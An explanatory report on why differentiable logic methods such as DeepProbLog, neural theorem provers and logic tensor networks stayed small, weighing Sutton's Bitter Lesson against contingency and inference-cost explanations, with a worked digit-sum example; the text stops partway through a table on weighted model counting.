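# Why Differentiable Logic Stayed Small: The Bitter Lesson and the Neurosymbolic Reply

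## Differentiable logic and the question of why it stayed small

Differentiable logic is a family of methods that rewrite logical inference as arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1, so that a neural network can learn through it. It is part of neurosymbolic AI, the wider field that combines neural networks with programs that work on explicit symbols. Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups built differentiable logic systems that learned well from few examples, and some of these systems produced rules that a person could read. The test problems were small, with a few thousand facts or tens of thousands of tiny images. Plain neural networks have since grown to hundreds of billions of parameters, while differentiable logic has stayed close to its original scale. Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which Richard Sutton,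 a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Others blame chance developments in hardware and funding, or the amount of computation that logical inference requires.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. To train it, a programmer defines a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong the output is on an example, and computes the gradient of that loss. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this step over many examples is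 called gradient descent. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus backward from the output to the earliest layers. The method needs the loss to change smoothly with the parameters. Where a small change in a parameter leaves the loss unchanged, that parameter's entry in the gradient is zero, and the gradient gives no direction for adjusting it.

A symbolic system, such as a logic engine, a solver or ordinary computer code, applies stated rules to explicit symbols. Given that Abe is Homer's father, that Homer is Bart's parent, and that a parent's father is a grandfather, a logic engine will always conclude that Abe is Bart's grandfather. Its steps are all-or-nothing. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) describes learning as search in a continuous space and reasoning as search that generally takes place in a discrete one. This difference causes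 trouble when a network feeds its output to a logic engine. If the network reads an image as a 3 and passes on the symbol "3", raising its confidence from 0.61 to 0.62 doesn't change what the engine receives, so no gradient passes back from the engine to the network.

Differentiable logic passes a value such as 0.61 directly into the logic instead of first converting it to true or false. It replaces "and" and "or" with operations such as multiplication and addition. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of these systems as letting gradients "flow through constraints during training".

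### Learning to read digits from sums

The field's standard exercise comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). The network is trained on pairs of images of handwritten digits, with each pair labeled only with the sum of its digits. A person supplies the rule of addition, and the network has to learn to read the digits from the sums alone. In this report, "neurosymbolic training" means training a network through a fixed symbolic program, with labels only for the program's final answer.

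Suppose a partly trained network is given a pair of images showing a 1 and a 2, labelled with their sum, 3. For the first image, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 1, 0.1 each to 0, 2 and 3, and 0.1 in total to the digits from 4 to 9. For the second, it assigns 0.5 to 2, 0.2 to 1, 0.1 each to 0 and 3, and 0.1 in total to the rest. Four pairs of digits add up to 3. The program treats the two images as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities of the two digits to get the probability of each pair.

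| First digit | Second digit | Probability of the pair | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 3% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 6% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 3% |
| | | Total: 0.34 | |

The probability that the sum is 3 is therefore 0.34. This calculation is a small example of weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all truth assignments that make a formula true. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total, here about 1.08. It would be 0 if the system assigned the right sum a probability of 1.

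The error signal depends on how the total changes with each of the network's outputs. The total contains the term 0.6 × 0.5, so if the first image's probability of being a 1 rose by 0.01, the total would rise by 0.005. The same increase would add 0.002 for the digit 2, 0.001 for 0 or 3, and nothing for 7, because no digit added to 7 gives 3. These rates of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 are the derivatives of the total with respect to the network's outputs. Dividing them by 0.34 and changing the sign gives the derivatives of the loss (about −1.47 for the digit 1), which ordinary backpropagation uses to compute the gradients for the network's weights.

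A digit classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. When the derivative is passed back through the softmax, the upward push on each score equals the digit's share in the last column minus its current probability. The score for "1" on the first image gets a push of 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28. The score for "2" gets 0.06 − 0.10, a slight push down, and the score for every digit above 3 is pushed down by that digit's full probability. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled digits gets the same form of push, with the label in place of the share. In effect, the logic has converted the label "the sum is 3" into a label for the first image that gives "1" a probability of 88 percent.

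At the start, with random parameters, the ten digits are about equally probable. Each of the four pairs that sum to 3 has a share of about a quarter, so the label 3 shows little more than that neither digit is larger than 3. Other sums are more informative, such as 0, which only two zeros make, and 18, which only two nines make. Examples like these help to identify the other digits.

In DeepProbLog the whole program takes two lines, one declaring that the network's outputs are digit probabilities and one giving the rule of addition. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) describes how the system evaluates it. The system first keeps only the parts of the program that bear on the question, which for a sum of 3 removes the digits from 4 upwards. It rewrites the rest as a true-or-false formula, compiles the formula into a diagram, and turns the diagram into an arithmetic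 circuit, with an addition for every "or" and a multiplication for every "and". The diagram is needed because adding the probabilities of two alternatives that can both be true counts their overlap twice, and the diagram divides the cases so that they never overlap. Each node of the circuit carries a probability and its derivatives, so one pass from bottom to top yields both the 0.34 and its rates of change.

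### Four systems and what they ran on

DeepProbLog was one of several designs from these years, and the designs differ in what they soften.

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, introduced neural theorem provers that let different names match partially. The provers follow backward chaining, the procedure behind the programming language Prolog. To prove that Abe is Bart's grandfather, the procedure finds a rule with a conclusion of that form and tries to prove the rule's conditions, working back until it reaches known facts. Ordinarily two names match only if they are identical. Rocktäschel and Riedel gave every name a vector, a list of numbers that training can adjust, and let two names match to the degree exp(−d), where d is the distance between their vectors. A rule about "grandfatherOf" then also applies to "grandpaOf", with a slightly lower score. A proof's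 score is that of its weakest match, and a query's score is that of its best proof. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors so that known facts score high and made-up ones score low. It can also fill in the predicates of a rule when a person has given only the rule's shape.

The drawback comes from the same formula. Because exp(−d) never reaches zero, hardly any match fails outright, and the network must keep branches that Prolog would drop at once. It therefore represents every possible proof up to a set depth, and Rocktäschel and Riedel wrote of "severe computational limitations". The provers beat ComplEx, a purely neural method for predicting missing facts, on three of four collections of facts, but only when trained with ComplEx as a helper. Alone, they fell behind it on two of the four. Two later papers, *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (2019) and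 *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020), take this enumeration of all proofs as their starting point.

Inductive logic programming is the task of finding rules from positive and negative examples. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) generated all the candidate rules that fit a template and repeatedly applied them together to the known facts. Earlier methods either included a rule or left it out, but here each rule had an adjustable weight, and gradient descent raised the weights of the rules that accounted for the examples. From the numbers 0 to 10, marked as even or not, the system found a correct recursive definition of "even", which holds for numbers of any size. To do so, it had to construct an auxiliary relation, "two more than". It also coped with up to 20 percent wrong labels, whereas a classical rule learner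 cannot tolerate any. But it often got stuck. On "divisible by three", with the numbers 0 to 6 as data, one random start in ten led to a correct definition. Evans and Grefenstette did not see this as a serious flaw, since one can run the system many times and keep the best result. Memory requirements restricted them to relations between at most two things, and they give this as the reason they did not use the larger standard datasets.

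DeepProbLog keeps its logical rules exact and makes only their inputs probabilistic. Manhaeve and colleagues tested it on adding pictured digits, comparing it with a convolutional network, the usual design for images, that took both pictures together and chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and ended up more accurate, with a digit reader of about 44,000 parameters. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers, which the convolutional network could not do because its list of answers was fixed. In another task, the network had to learn when to swap two numbers inside a sorting program. Training time to perfect accuracy rose from 11 seconds for lists of two numbers to 245 seconds for lists of six. These times depend on both the time per inference and the number of training steps, so they do not isolate the effect of the logic. The sorting runs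 also used an ordinary processor, and the implementation handled examples one by one instead of in the batches that make neural training fast.

Logic tensor networks, which go back to *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), represent each object as a vector and each predicate, such as "is a cat", as a small network that outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. The fuller account in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) interprets this number as a degree of confidence that the statement is true. Fuzzy logic then computes the value of a formula from the values of its parts. In one common version, "if A then B" has the value 1 − A + B, capped at 1. If "this is a cat" has the value 0.9 and "it has a tail" has the value 0.3, the rule that cats have tails scores 0.4, and training adjusts the networks to raise the score. Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017), in *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image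 Interpretation*, average such scores over many objects, so a tailless cat lowers the rule's value without refuting it.

They applied the method to photographs, to label objects and identify which were parts of others. A conventional detector, Fast R-CNN, supplied the input. For indoor objects, the networks with rules about parts and wholes scored 0.800 on a standard measure of labelling quality (1 is perfect), compared with 0.756 for the detector alone. With half the training data, they still scored 0.767. For animals and vehicles, the detector alone did slightly better.

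The sizes of all these tests fit in a short table.

| System | Test | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Neural theorem provers | Countries (geography) | 1,158 facts |
| | Nations (political relations) | 2,565 facts |
| | UMLS (medical concepts) | 6,529 facts |
| | Kinship (family terms) | 10,686 facts |
| Differentiable inductive logic programming | 20 rule-learning tasks | 11 labelled numbers for "even", 7 for "divisible by three" |
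| DeepProbLog | Digit addition | Pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits |
| | Sorting | Training lists of 2 to 6 numbers |
| | A game with coins and balls | 256 training and 64 test examples |
| Logic tensor networks | PASCAL-Part (photographs) | 10,103 images, 59 kinds of object and part |

For comparison, the 2012 ImageNet contest already offered about 1.2 million training images. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about four million times as many as DeepProbLog's digit reader.

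Small tests do not by themselves prove that these systems could not scale. Learning from little data was one of their selling points, and a task with eleven examples demonstrates it well. Evans and Grefenstette are the clearest case of researchers who wanted larger problems but could not fit them into memory. But small tests persisted. Donadello and colleagues announced in 2017 that they would move on to larger image collections. Six years later, *logLTN* (2023), a variant of the method that computes with logarithms, again included PASCAL-Part among its tests, this time with labels for only 5 percent of the training data. Work on the approach continues, and *ANDRE* (2026), a successor to Evans and Grefenstette's rule learner, claims to scale to large knowledge bases.

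### Kautz's six types

All this concerns one part of neurosymbolic AI. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist who has long worked on automated reasoning, sorted the field into six types in a lecture at the 2020 AAAI conference. The table follows d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's account of his scheme. The last column, added here, shows whether training has to send gradients through the symbolic part.

| Type | How the parts join | Examples | Gradients through the symbols? |
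|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plain neural network with symbols, such as words, as input and output | Translation, question answering | No |
| 2 | A symbolic problem solver that calls on a neural network | AlphaGo, which combines a network with tree search | No |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic system with different jobs that exchange inputs and outputs | The neuro-symbolic concept learner; DeepProbLog | Only in some designs |
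| 4 | Symbolic knowledge that goes into the network's training data | A network trained to do symbolic mathematics | No |
| 5 | Logical rules turned into soft constraints on the network's loss | Logic tensor networks; tensor product representations | Yes |
| 6 | True symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine | None yet in full, as of 2020 | Depends on the design |

As d'Avila Garcez and Lamb remark, Kautz's type 1 stretches the word "neurosymbolic" a good deal, because it includes every language model. How broadly to define the word is part of the dispute, and a broad definition makes it much easier to claim that neurosymbolic AI has won.

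Differentiable logic belongs most clearly to type 5. There the rule is a term in the loss, so a rule without a gradient could not teach the network anything. DeepProbLog is closer to type 3, since its network and its logic remain separate, each a black box to the other, and meet only at a list of probabilities. The neural theorem provers and the rule learner of Evans and Grefenstette are harder to place. Both build the act of inference into a network, which leans towards type 6, although Kautz expects a type 6 system to handle combinatorial reasoning on a scale that neither approached. (He also made a forecast about this type, which belongs with the other forecasts.)

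Most of the system types in the table don't need gradients to pass through symbols. AlphaGo's tree search uses its network's outputs, but backpropagation doesn't run through the search. In type 4, the symbolic work is finished before training begins. A type 3 system can train its network on labelled digits or objects in the usual way and add the logic afterwards. Li and colleagues describe a newer approach, neurosymbolic prompting, that involves even less training. A pretrained language model translates a question into symbols, and a solver then works out the answer. The symbolic part can be fully discrete.

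Even when the only labels are for final answers, passing gradients through the logic is one of several ways to train the network. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, list the belief that the symbolic component must be differentiable as a misconception. One of their counterexamples, EM-NeSy, computes how probable each reading of the symbols is, given the correct answer, and trains the network on those probabilities as if they were labels. The shares in the last column of the digit example are such probabilities, and any engine able to compute them could supply the network's targets, whether or not a derivative can pass through it. Marra and colleagues note that with exact inference, the method reproduces the usual gradient. Another approach, abductive learning, revises the network's guesses until they agree with the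 rules and then uses the revised guesses as labels. The failure of differentiable logic to grow would therefore not rule out these other ways of learning through logic, though any method that uses exact shares still has to do the computation they require.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

All three explanations predict that neural networks would grow and differentiable logic would not, so this outcome does not favor any of them. Useful evidence has to come from cases where their predictions differ.

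The compute explanation applies Sutton's lesson to differentiable logic, holding that it lost because general methods that use more computation always win. On this view, the hand-written rule of addition provides a head start that a larger network with more data eventually makes up. This could be tested by giving a system with the rule and one without it the same growing budget of data and computation, on a task where the logic takes little compute to run. If the system with the rule led early but the plain network later overtook it, that would support the compute explanation, because neither the computational demands of inference nor neglect could account for the result. A lead that lasted at every budget would count against the explanation. If the logic ran out of memory before the comparison was complete, the explanation would remain untested. Manhaeve and colleagues' learning curves cover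 only the early part of such a comparison, where the system with the rule was well ahead.

According to the contingency explanation, differentiable logic stayed small because hardware, software, funding and fashion happened to favour neural networks. Graphics processors excel at large, regular blocks of multiplication, and a circuit compiled from a logical formula is usually irregular. Research culture may also have mattered. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb attribute slow progress partly to a scientific culture that rewards work in silos. Marra and colleagues cite private companies' disproportionate data and computing power as a reason for academics not to compete with them on products. If ordinary engineering, such as batching and code for graphics processors, and a well-funded team made differentiable logic competitive on large benchmarks without new mathematics, that would show it had stayed small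 by accident. DeepProbLog's one-by-one processing in 2018 left plenty of room for that kind of improvement.

The early record complicates this argument, however, because these researchers had access to the tools used for neural networks. Evans and Grefenstette worked at DeepMind, a well-funded laboratory, though an employer's name is weak evidence about a project's budget. Rocktäschel and Riedel already ran many proofs in parallel on graphics processors, and Donadello and colleagues built their system on TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks.

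The inference-cost explanation makes the narrower claim that exact logical inference takes too much computation to use inside a training loop, where it must be repeated for example after example. Distinguishing this explanation from contingency requires looking at how running time grows with the size of the problem. Better hardware and code divide the running time by some factor, but combinatorial growth multiplies it with every piece added to the problem. For example, a program for addition that lists all pairs of numbers with a given sum may face 10 pairs for one-digit numbers, 1,000 for three-digit numbers and a million for six-digit numbers, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only three more digits. Carrying from column to column avoids the list, so the growth depends heavily on whether the problem has a structure that permits such shortcuts. Inference cost is the better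 explanation if the growth stays steep despite good engineering, but if the growth flattens, contingency is more likely.

Separating the computing demands of inference from the compute explanation requires looking outside the training loop. A solver or proof checker that runs on a network's finished output is also a product of human knowledge, but it runs inference once per question and never during training. If such combinations succeed at large scale while systems with exact inference in the training loop stall, then the use of symbols was not itself what held differentiable logic back, and the claim that general methods always win would be too broad for this case. If these combinations also fade as networks grow, Sutton's lesson would be the stronger explanation.

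The slowness of exact inference does not easily explain why logic tensor networks stayed small, because they do no exact inference. They compute a fuzzy formula's value directly from its parts, and Donadello and colleagues report that running time grows only linearly with the number of rules. That result leaves out the number of objects, and a rule about pairs can take much longer to evaluate as objects are added. The literature disagrees on how much this matters. Rocktäschel and Riedel wrote that logic tensor networks must spell out every rule for all its objects, while Donadello and colleagues wrote that theirs need not. Still, researchers were running the method on PASCAL-Part as late as 2023, even though its running time grows comparatively slowly, so something other than exact inference probably limited it. The 2017 results suggest a possible reason. The rules helped with indoor objects,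 but the purely neural detector did better without them on animals and vehicles, by 0.05 and 0.037. If rules help less wherever the network is already good, then every improvement in networks makes them less useful, which would fit the compute explanation. But these results come from a single dataset and a 2015 detector, which is far too little evidence to settle the question.

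## What the bitter lesson argues and how far it covers differentiable logic

The compute explanation rests on an essay of about a page and a half that mentions neither logic nor symbols. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) discusses chess, Go, speech and vision, so applying its conclusion to a system like DeepProbLog requires working out which parts of the system Sutton was arguing against. He did have symbolic AI in mind. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said the essay came from decades of watching people try to build smart systems, and at least as much from the symbolic AI he had lived through as from anything happening in 2019.

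### The argument

Sutton numbers the historical observations behind the lesson. Together with what he writes about computation, they make an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Within slightly more time than a typical research project takes, researchers have vastly more of it.
2. Search (trying out many possibilities and keeping the best) and learning both go on improving as computation grows.
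3. Knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps at once, but the gains level off. It also tends to complicate a method, which then makes poorer use of extra computation.
4. Time spent on building in knowledge is time not spent on search and learning, and researchers grow attached to what they have built.

He concludes that general methods win in the long run, by a large margin.

Much depends on the third premise. If a hand-written rule gives a fixed head start, exponential growth in computation will eventually outweigh it, however large it is. But if the rule lets a system manage with a tenth of the data at every scale, the advantage never disappears, because the system with the rule benefits from cheaper computation too. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trained at MIT, described savings of about this size in a Nature article republished as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock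 Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). She said that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy on questions about how objects in a scene relate to each other, and that adding symbolic techniques cuts that to a tenth. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold saving is worth about five years of waiting. To show that the system with the rule eventually falls behind, Sutton must show that the rule hinders further growth or takes up time that researchers could have spent better.

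His evidence for that is historical. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Some twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with neural networks.

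Chess supports the bitter lesson less clearly than it seems to. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and self-described outsider to the subject, went back to the overview paper by three of the builders of Deep Blue, the 1997 program. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which encoded expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way could capture another pawn, and this mattered in the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses that a program that taught itself from the rules alone would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Such a program, AlphaZero, came to dominate two decades later, and it is a much better example for Sutton. Even so, he told Sequoia Capital that the result "could have gone either way".

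Sutton concludes from this history that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build only the "meta-methods" by which a machine can find such things for itself. A person can accept the history and still reject the advice. Nielsen remarks that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which leaves open what to work on for the next five. Den Hengst (2019) argued in an early reply that practical, domain-specific research had brought AI the datasets and funding it was enjoying. It is also uncertain how long the pattern will last. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the lesson would survive the arrival of human-level AI. Sutton called it an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

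### Which part of DeepProbLog is the human knowledge?

DeepProbLog combines a neural network that reads digits, a procedure that calculates the probability of an answer, and a short program that a person wrote. The network learns by gradient descent, a general method that Sutton does not object to.

DeepProbLog's inference is a form of search, in that it covers every combination of digits that fits the label. But Sutton says the methods he favours must find good approximations, and DeepProbLog's exact inference doesn't. A chess program can stop looking ahead at any point and still have a move to play, and with more time it usually finds a better one. Exact inference produces no answer until it has accounted for every case. A faster computer therefore lets it solve a larger problem, but only a slightly larger one when each added digit multiplies the number of cases.

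The remaining part is the program, in which a person specified that each image shows one of ten digits and wrote down the rule of addition. According to Hu Hanyan (胡含嫣, 2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton repeated at a conference in July 2026 that researchers should let the agent discover regularities rather than build in those that humans have already found. Addition seems a clear example of such a regularity.

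Yet AlphaZero also started from rules that people supplied. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, and the program had to learn everything else. Similarly, the rule of addition in the digit exercise determines what the labels mean but contains nothing about what a 3 looks like. The network could even be trained without gradients through the logic. It would guess two digits, ordinary code would add them, and the network would get a reward when the sum was right. This would be reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, with the same human-written rule. The network would probably learn more slowly, since a wrong guess would give it no information about the right one, but it is hard to see how Sutton could object to the rule itself.

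Sutton's criticism does apply in full to a rule like "cats have tails", the kind that logic tensor networks use. The rule is a rough human summary with exceptions, and a network could learn it unaided from enough photographs.

The bitter lesson applies least to Evans and Grefenstette's rule learner, where a person supplies only a template and gradient descent finds the rule. If built-in knowledge were what kept differentiable logic small, this system should have had the best prospects of the group, but it ran out of memory on relations among more than two things. The templates were human knowledge too, and one system proves little, but its trouble was how much computation inference took.

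### Prediction or hindsight

DeepProbLog came out a year before Sutton's essay, so its later development could in principle have tested the lesson. Sutton describes a sequence in which built-in knowledge helps, stops helping, and is then overtaken by an approach based on scaling. The early results, with DeepProbLog ahead of a plain network, fit the beginning of this sequence. The point where built-in knowledge stops helping is harder to find, because at least two of the early systems ran into limits of memory or computation first.

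The bitter lesson also doesn't specify when, or at what scale, general methods should overtake those built on human knowledge. If differentiable logic had flourished by now, a defender of the lesson could have said that the long run had not yet arrived, or credited the success to gradients and search. Because the lesson could have accommodated either outcome, the fact that differentiable logic stayed small lends it little support.

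The remark that human knowledge complicates methods comes closer to a real prediction, and the irregular circuits of compiled logic are a good example. But these circuits also run poorly on graphics processors, which supports the contingency explanation, so we can't use them to tell whether that explanation or the compute explanation is right.

Nielsen also questions Sutton's choice of cases. Nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and better algorithms based on human understanding have done more than Moore's law to advance the factoring of large integers. He anticipates the reply that these aren't AI problems, and thinks it only avoids the difficulty by definition. Sutton is entitled to limit his claim to AI, but the limit is awkward here because only part of the digit exercise falls within it. Reading handwriting is the sort of problem Sutton had in mind,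 and adding two numbers is what a pocket calculator does. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that the lesson holds mainly in domains where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. On that reading, the lesson covers the network's half of the task and has little bearing on the addition.

### Objections to the lesson, and some replies

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed to convolution, the design behind the successful image networks of the time. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People built this in deliberately, and Brooks estimated that making a network learn it would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and the training regime,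 and encode what they want the system to learn in the labels. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to describe the result as success without human knowledge, because the human effort had only moved to these design and labelling choices.

The essay itself gives him some support. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks use convolution "and certain kinds of invariances", and a few lines later lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Invariance to an object's position is a symmetry. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, raises the same difficulty in a milder form. It has no built-in grammar, but its designers chose to let each word draw directly on the other words in view, and this choice scaled extremely well.

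In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton answers that he never denied the need for "fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation. This defends the lesson but also weakens it. If the test for a piece of structure is whether it scales, its human origin no longer counts against it, and researchers may have to try it at scale to learn whether it passes.

The later history of convolution gives the bitter lesson more support. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer with very little image-specific design. With about a million training images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after training on hundreds of millions it did better, as the lesson predicts. Whether a logical rule would also lose its advantage as data grows depends on the rule. The first commenter under Brooks's post said the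 trick is to encode knowledge so that it rules out only incorrect solutions. Addition passes that test at any scale, but the rule about cats and tails fails it.

Brooks also thought that relying on more and more computation was not a sustainable way to make progress. Most university departments already could not afford to train on billions of examples, Moore's law was slowing, and a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain runs on 20. Nielsen expected Moore's law to slow more gently, with perhaps another millionfold increase in computation per unit cost over the next few decades, and guessed that many organisations would become willing to spend millions of dollars on training. Both spending and progress have continued so far, although Brooks was right that the expense excludes most university departments. His other worry was that special-purpose chips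 would lock in the network designs of the day. This supports the contingency explanation more than it refutes Sutton, because chips made for today's networks put any other design at a disadvantage, whatever its merits.

Sutton's premises concern computation and hardly mention data. Den Hengst noted an April 2019 reply by Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, that focused on this omission. Welling argued that designers can leave out most of their assumptions when they have enough data, but need human knowledge to fill the gaps when they don't. Games suit Sutton's case because a program that plays itself can generate as much data as it needs. At the other extreme, Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, a branch of physics, are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning until someone builds in the symmetries.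 Differentiable logic did best where labels were scarce, which is consistent with Welling's argument. If he was right, that advantage might shrink in fields that later acquired huge datasets.

The Scientific American article also cites chess against Sutton. It offers Stockfish, the strongest chess program, as evidence that he underrates symbolic methods, because it pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. But exploring a tree of moves is what Sutton means by search, and it was his first example. He expected human judgement about positions to disappear, and in Stockfish it did in 2024, when the developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation and left that job to the network. Stockfish therefore supports both symbolic methods and the bitter lesson. It counts against a cruder version of the lesson, that large networks need nothing else.

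The cruder version is common. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI, mostly criticizes the hard reading. In *Game over for pure LLMs* (2025), he calls the essay great but also "overstated, and fatally flawed", and summarizes its thesis as the claim that progress has always come from scaling and never from hand engineering. Sutton did not go that far. He granted that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and that relying on knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict in principle. But he also wrote that computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run", which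 makes the hard reading understandable.

### Language models, and the argument with Marcus

Sutton disagrees with the many people who took the rise of large language models as the lesson's greatest confirmation. He told Patel that these models absorb massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. Adding more text improves them, which feels good, and he sees this as the way a bitter lesson typically begins. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

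Sutton's deeper complaint is that learning what a person would say next gives a language model no goal and no way to find out, in normal use, whether what it said was right. Patel objected that models trained with rewards had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that mathematics was different, closer to "standard planning", because it involves working out the consequences of given assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

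Rogers goes further and suggests that language models may be evidence against the lesson, because they rely on the scale of human data as well as on computation. This is a serious problem for the compute explanation. The large networks that overtook differentiable logic absorbed human knowledge from trillions of words of text, which nobody had to translate into logic, while a system like DeepProbLog needs someone to write the rules for each new task. A more modest claim fits the facts better, namely that knowledge a machine can absorb from data scales further than knowledge people have to formalise by hand. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask uses this point against Sutton's own programme, arguing that a machine that relearned everything from scratch would give up an enormous saving in computation.

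These doubts did not bring Sutton closer to neurosymbolic AI. In November 2025 he told Nature, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that the lesson still applied and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The article includes no further argument from him, and it is unclear from the quote whether he objects to the symbols or to the manual crafting.

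Sutton's later remarks suggest that he objects to the hand-crafting. In a 2026 talk covered in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said that discovery requires a system to generate variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. He considered some systems capable of this, including AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A proof checker can evaluate attempts in mathematics, and programs can be evaluated by running them. Proof checkers and the systems that run code are both symbolic and designed by hand. He also told Sequoia Capital that a machine can already plan in mathematics, because Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, determines how each step changes the state of the proof. Sutton seems content for a symbolic system to set the rules or judge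 the results, but he objects when people use one to supply the ideas.

Marcus nevertheless claimed Sutton as an ally. Soon after the interview with Patel, Marcus wrote that you could replace Sutton's name with his own in a summary of it and change nothing else. He had reason to be pleased, because supporters of scaling had quoted Sutton against him for years. Now Sutton too was saying that predicting text is not enough and that an intelligent system needs a world model, meaning an internal account of what would happen if it took a given action.

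But Sutton thinks language models depend too much on what humans know, while Marcus thinks they have too little of the structure of human thought. Marcus describes the difference more mildly, writing that Sutton would put more weight on reinforcement learning and he himself more on neurosymbolic methods and innate constraints, and that both may be necessary. They disagree more sharply elsewhere, where Marcus says in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that AI has to learn from how humans reason and represent complex concepts, and Sutton's essay warns against building in "how we think we think". Sutton's change of tone therefore doesn't help the case for differentiable logic, because the remedy he proposes leaves even less room for hand-written rules than language models do.

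At the Royal Society in October 2025, according to *75 Years of the Turing Test*, Marcus conceded that the bitter lesson had been broadly true of the past decade but said that scaling was now reaching its limits. Progress since then has been fast enough to make his claim about limits look premature. Marcus would reply that the progress owes much to symbolic parts. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that the large companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods. His example is Claude Code, which Sutton praises for testing its own output. Running a program and reading the result doesn't require passing a gradient through the program, so Claude Code's success is not evidence for differentiable logic, whichever of them is right about it.

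## Theory: the cost of exact inference and the limits of neural reasoning

Evans and Grefenstette's rule learner ran out of memory even though no person wrote its rules, which raises the question of how much time and memory inference itself requires. Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, has precise results on this question, as well as results on what transformers can compute. People have used arguments of this kind to claim both that neurosymbolic methods cannot scale and that neural networks can never learn to reason like a logic engine.

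### Weighted model counting

In the digit exercise, the program added up the probabilities of the four pairs that make 3. Weighted model counting is the general form of that sum. It starts from a formula φ made of true-or-false variables, each with some probability of being true. Logicians call an assignment of truth values that makes φ true a "model" of φ (the word has nothing to do with language models here). The count is

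WMC(φ) = Σ (over all models I of φ) Π (over all literals ℓ in I) w(ℓ)

A literal is a variable or its negation. The weight w(x) is the probability that x is true, and the weight of "not x" is 1 − w(x). A model of a logical formula is an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. Each model's probability is the product of its literals' weights, and the formula's probability is the sum over its models. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through the formula "(a or b) and (not b or c)", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25 for a, b and c. Four of the eight possible assignments are models.

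| a | b | c | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
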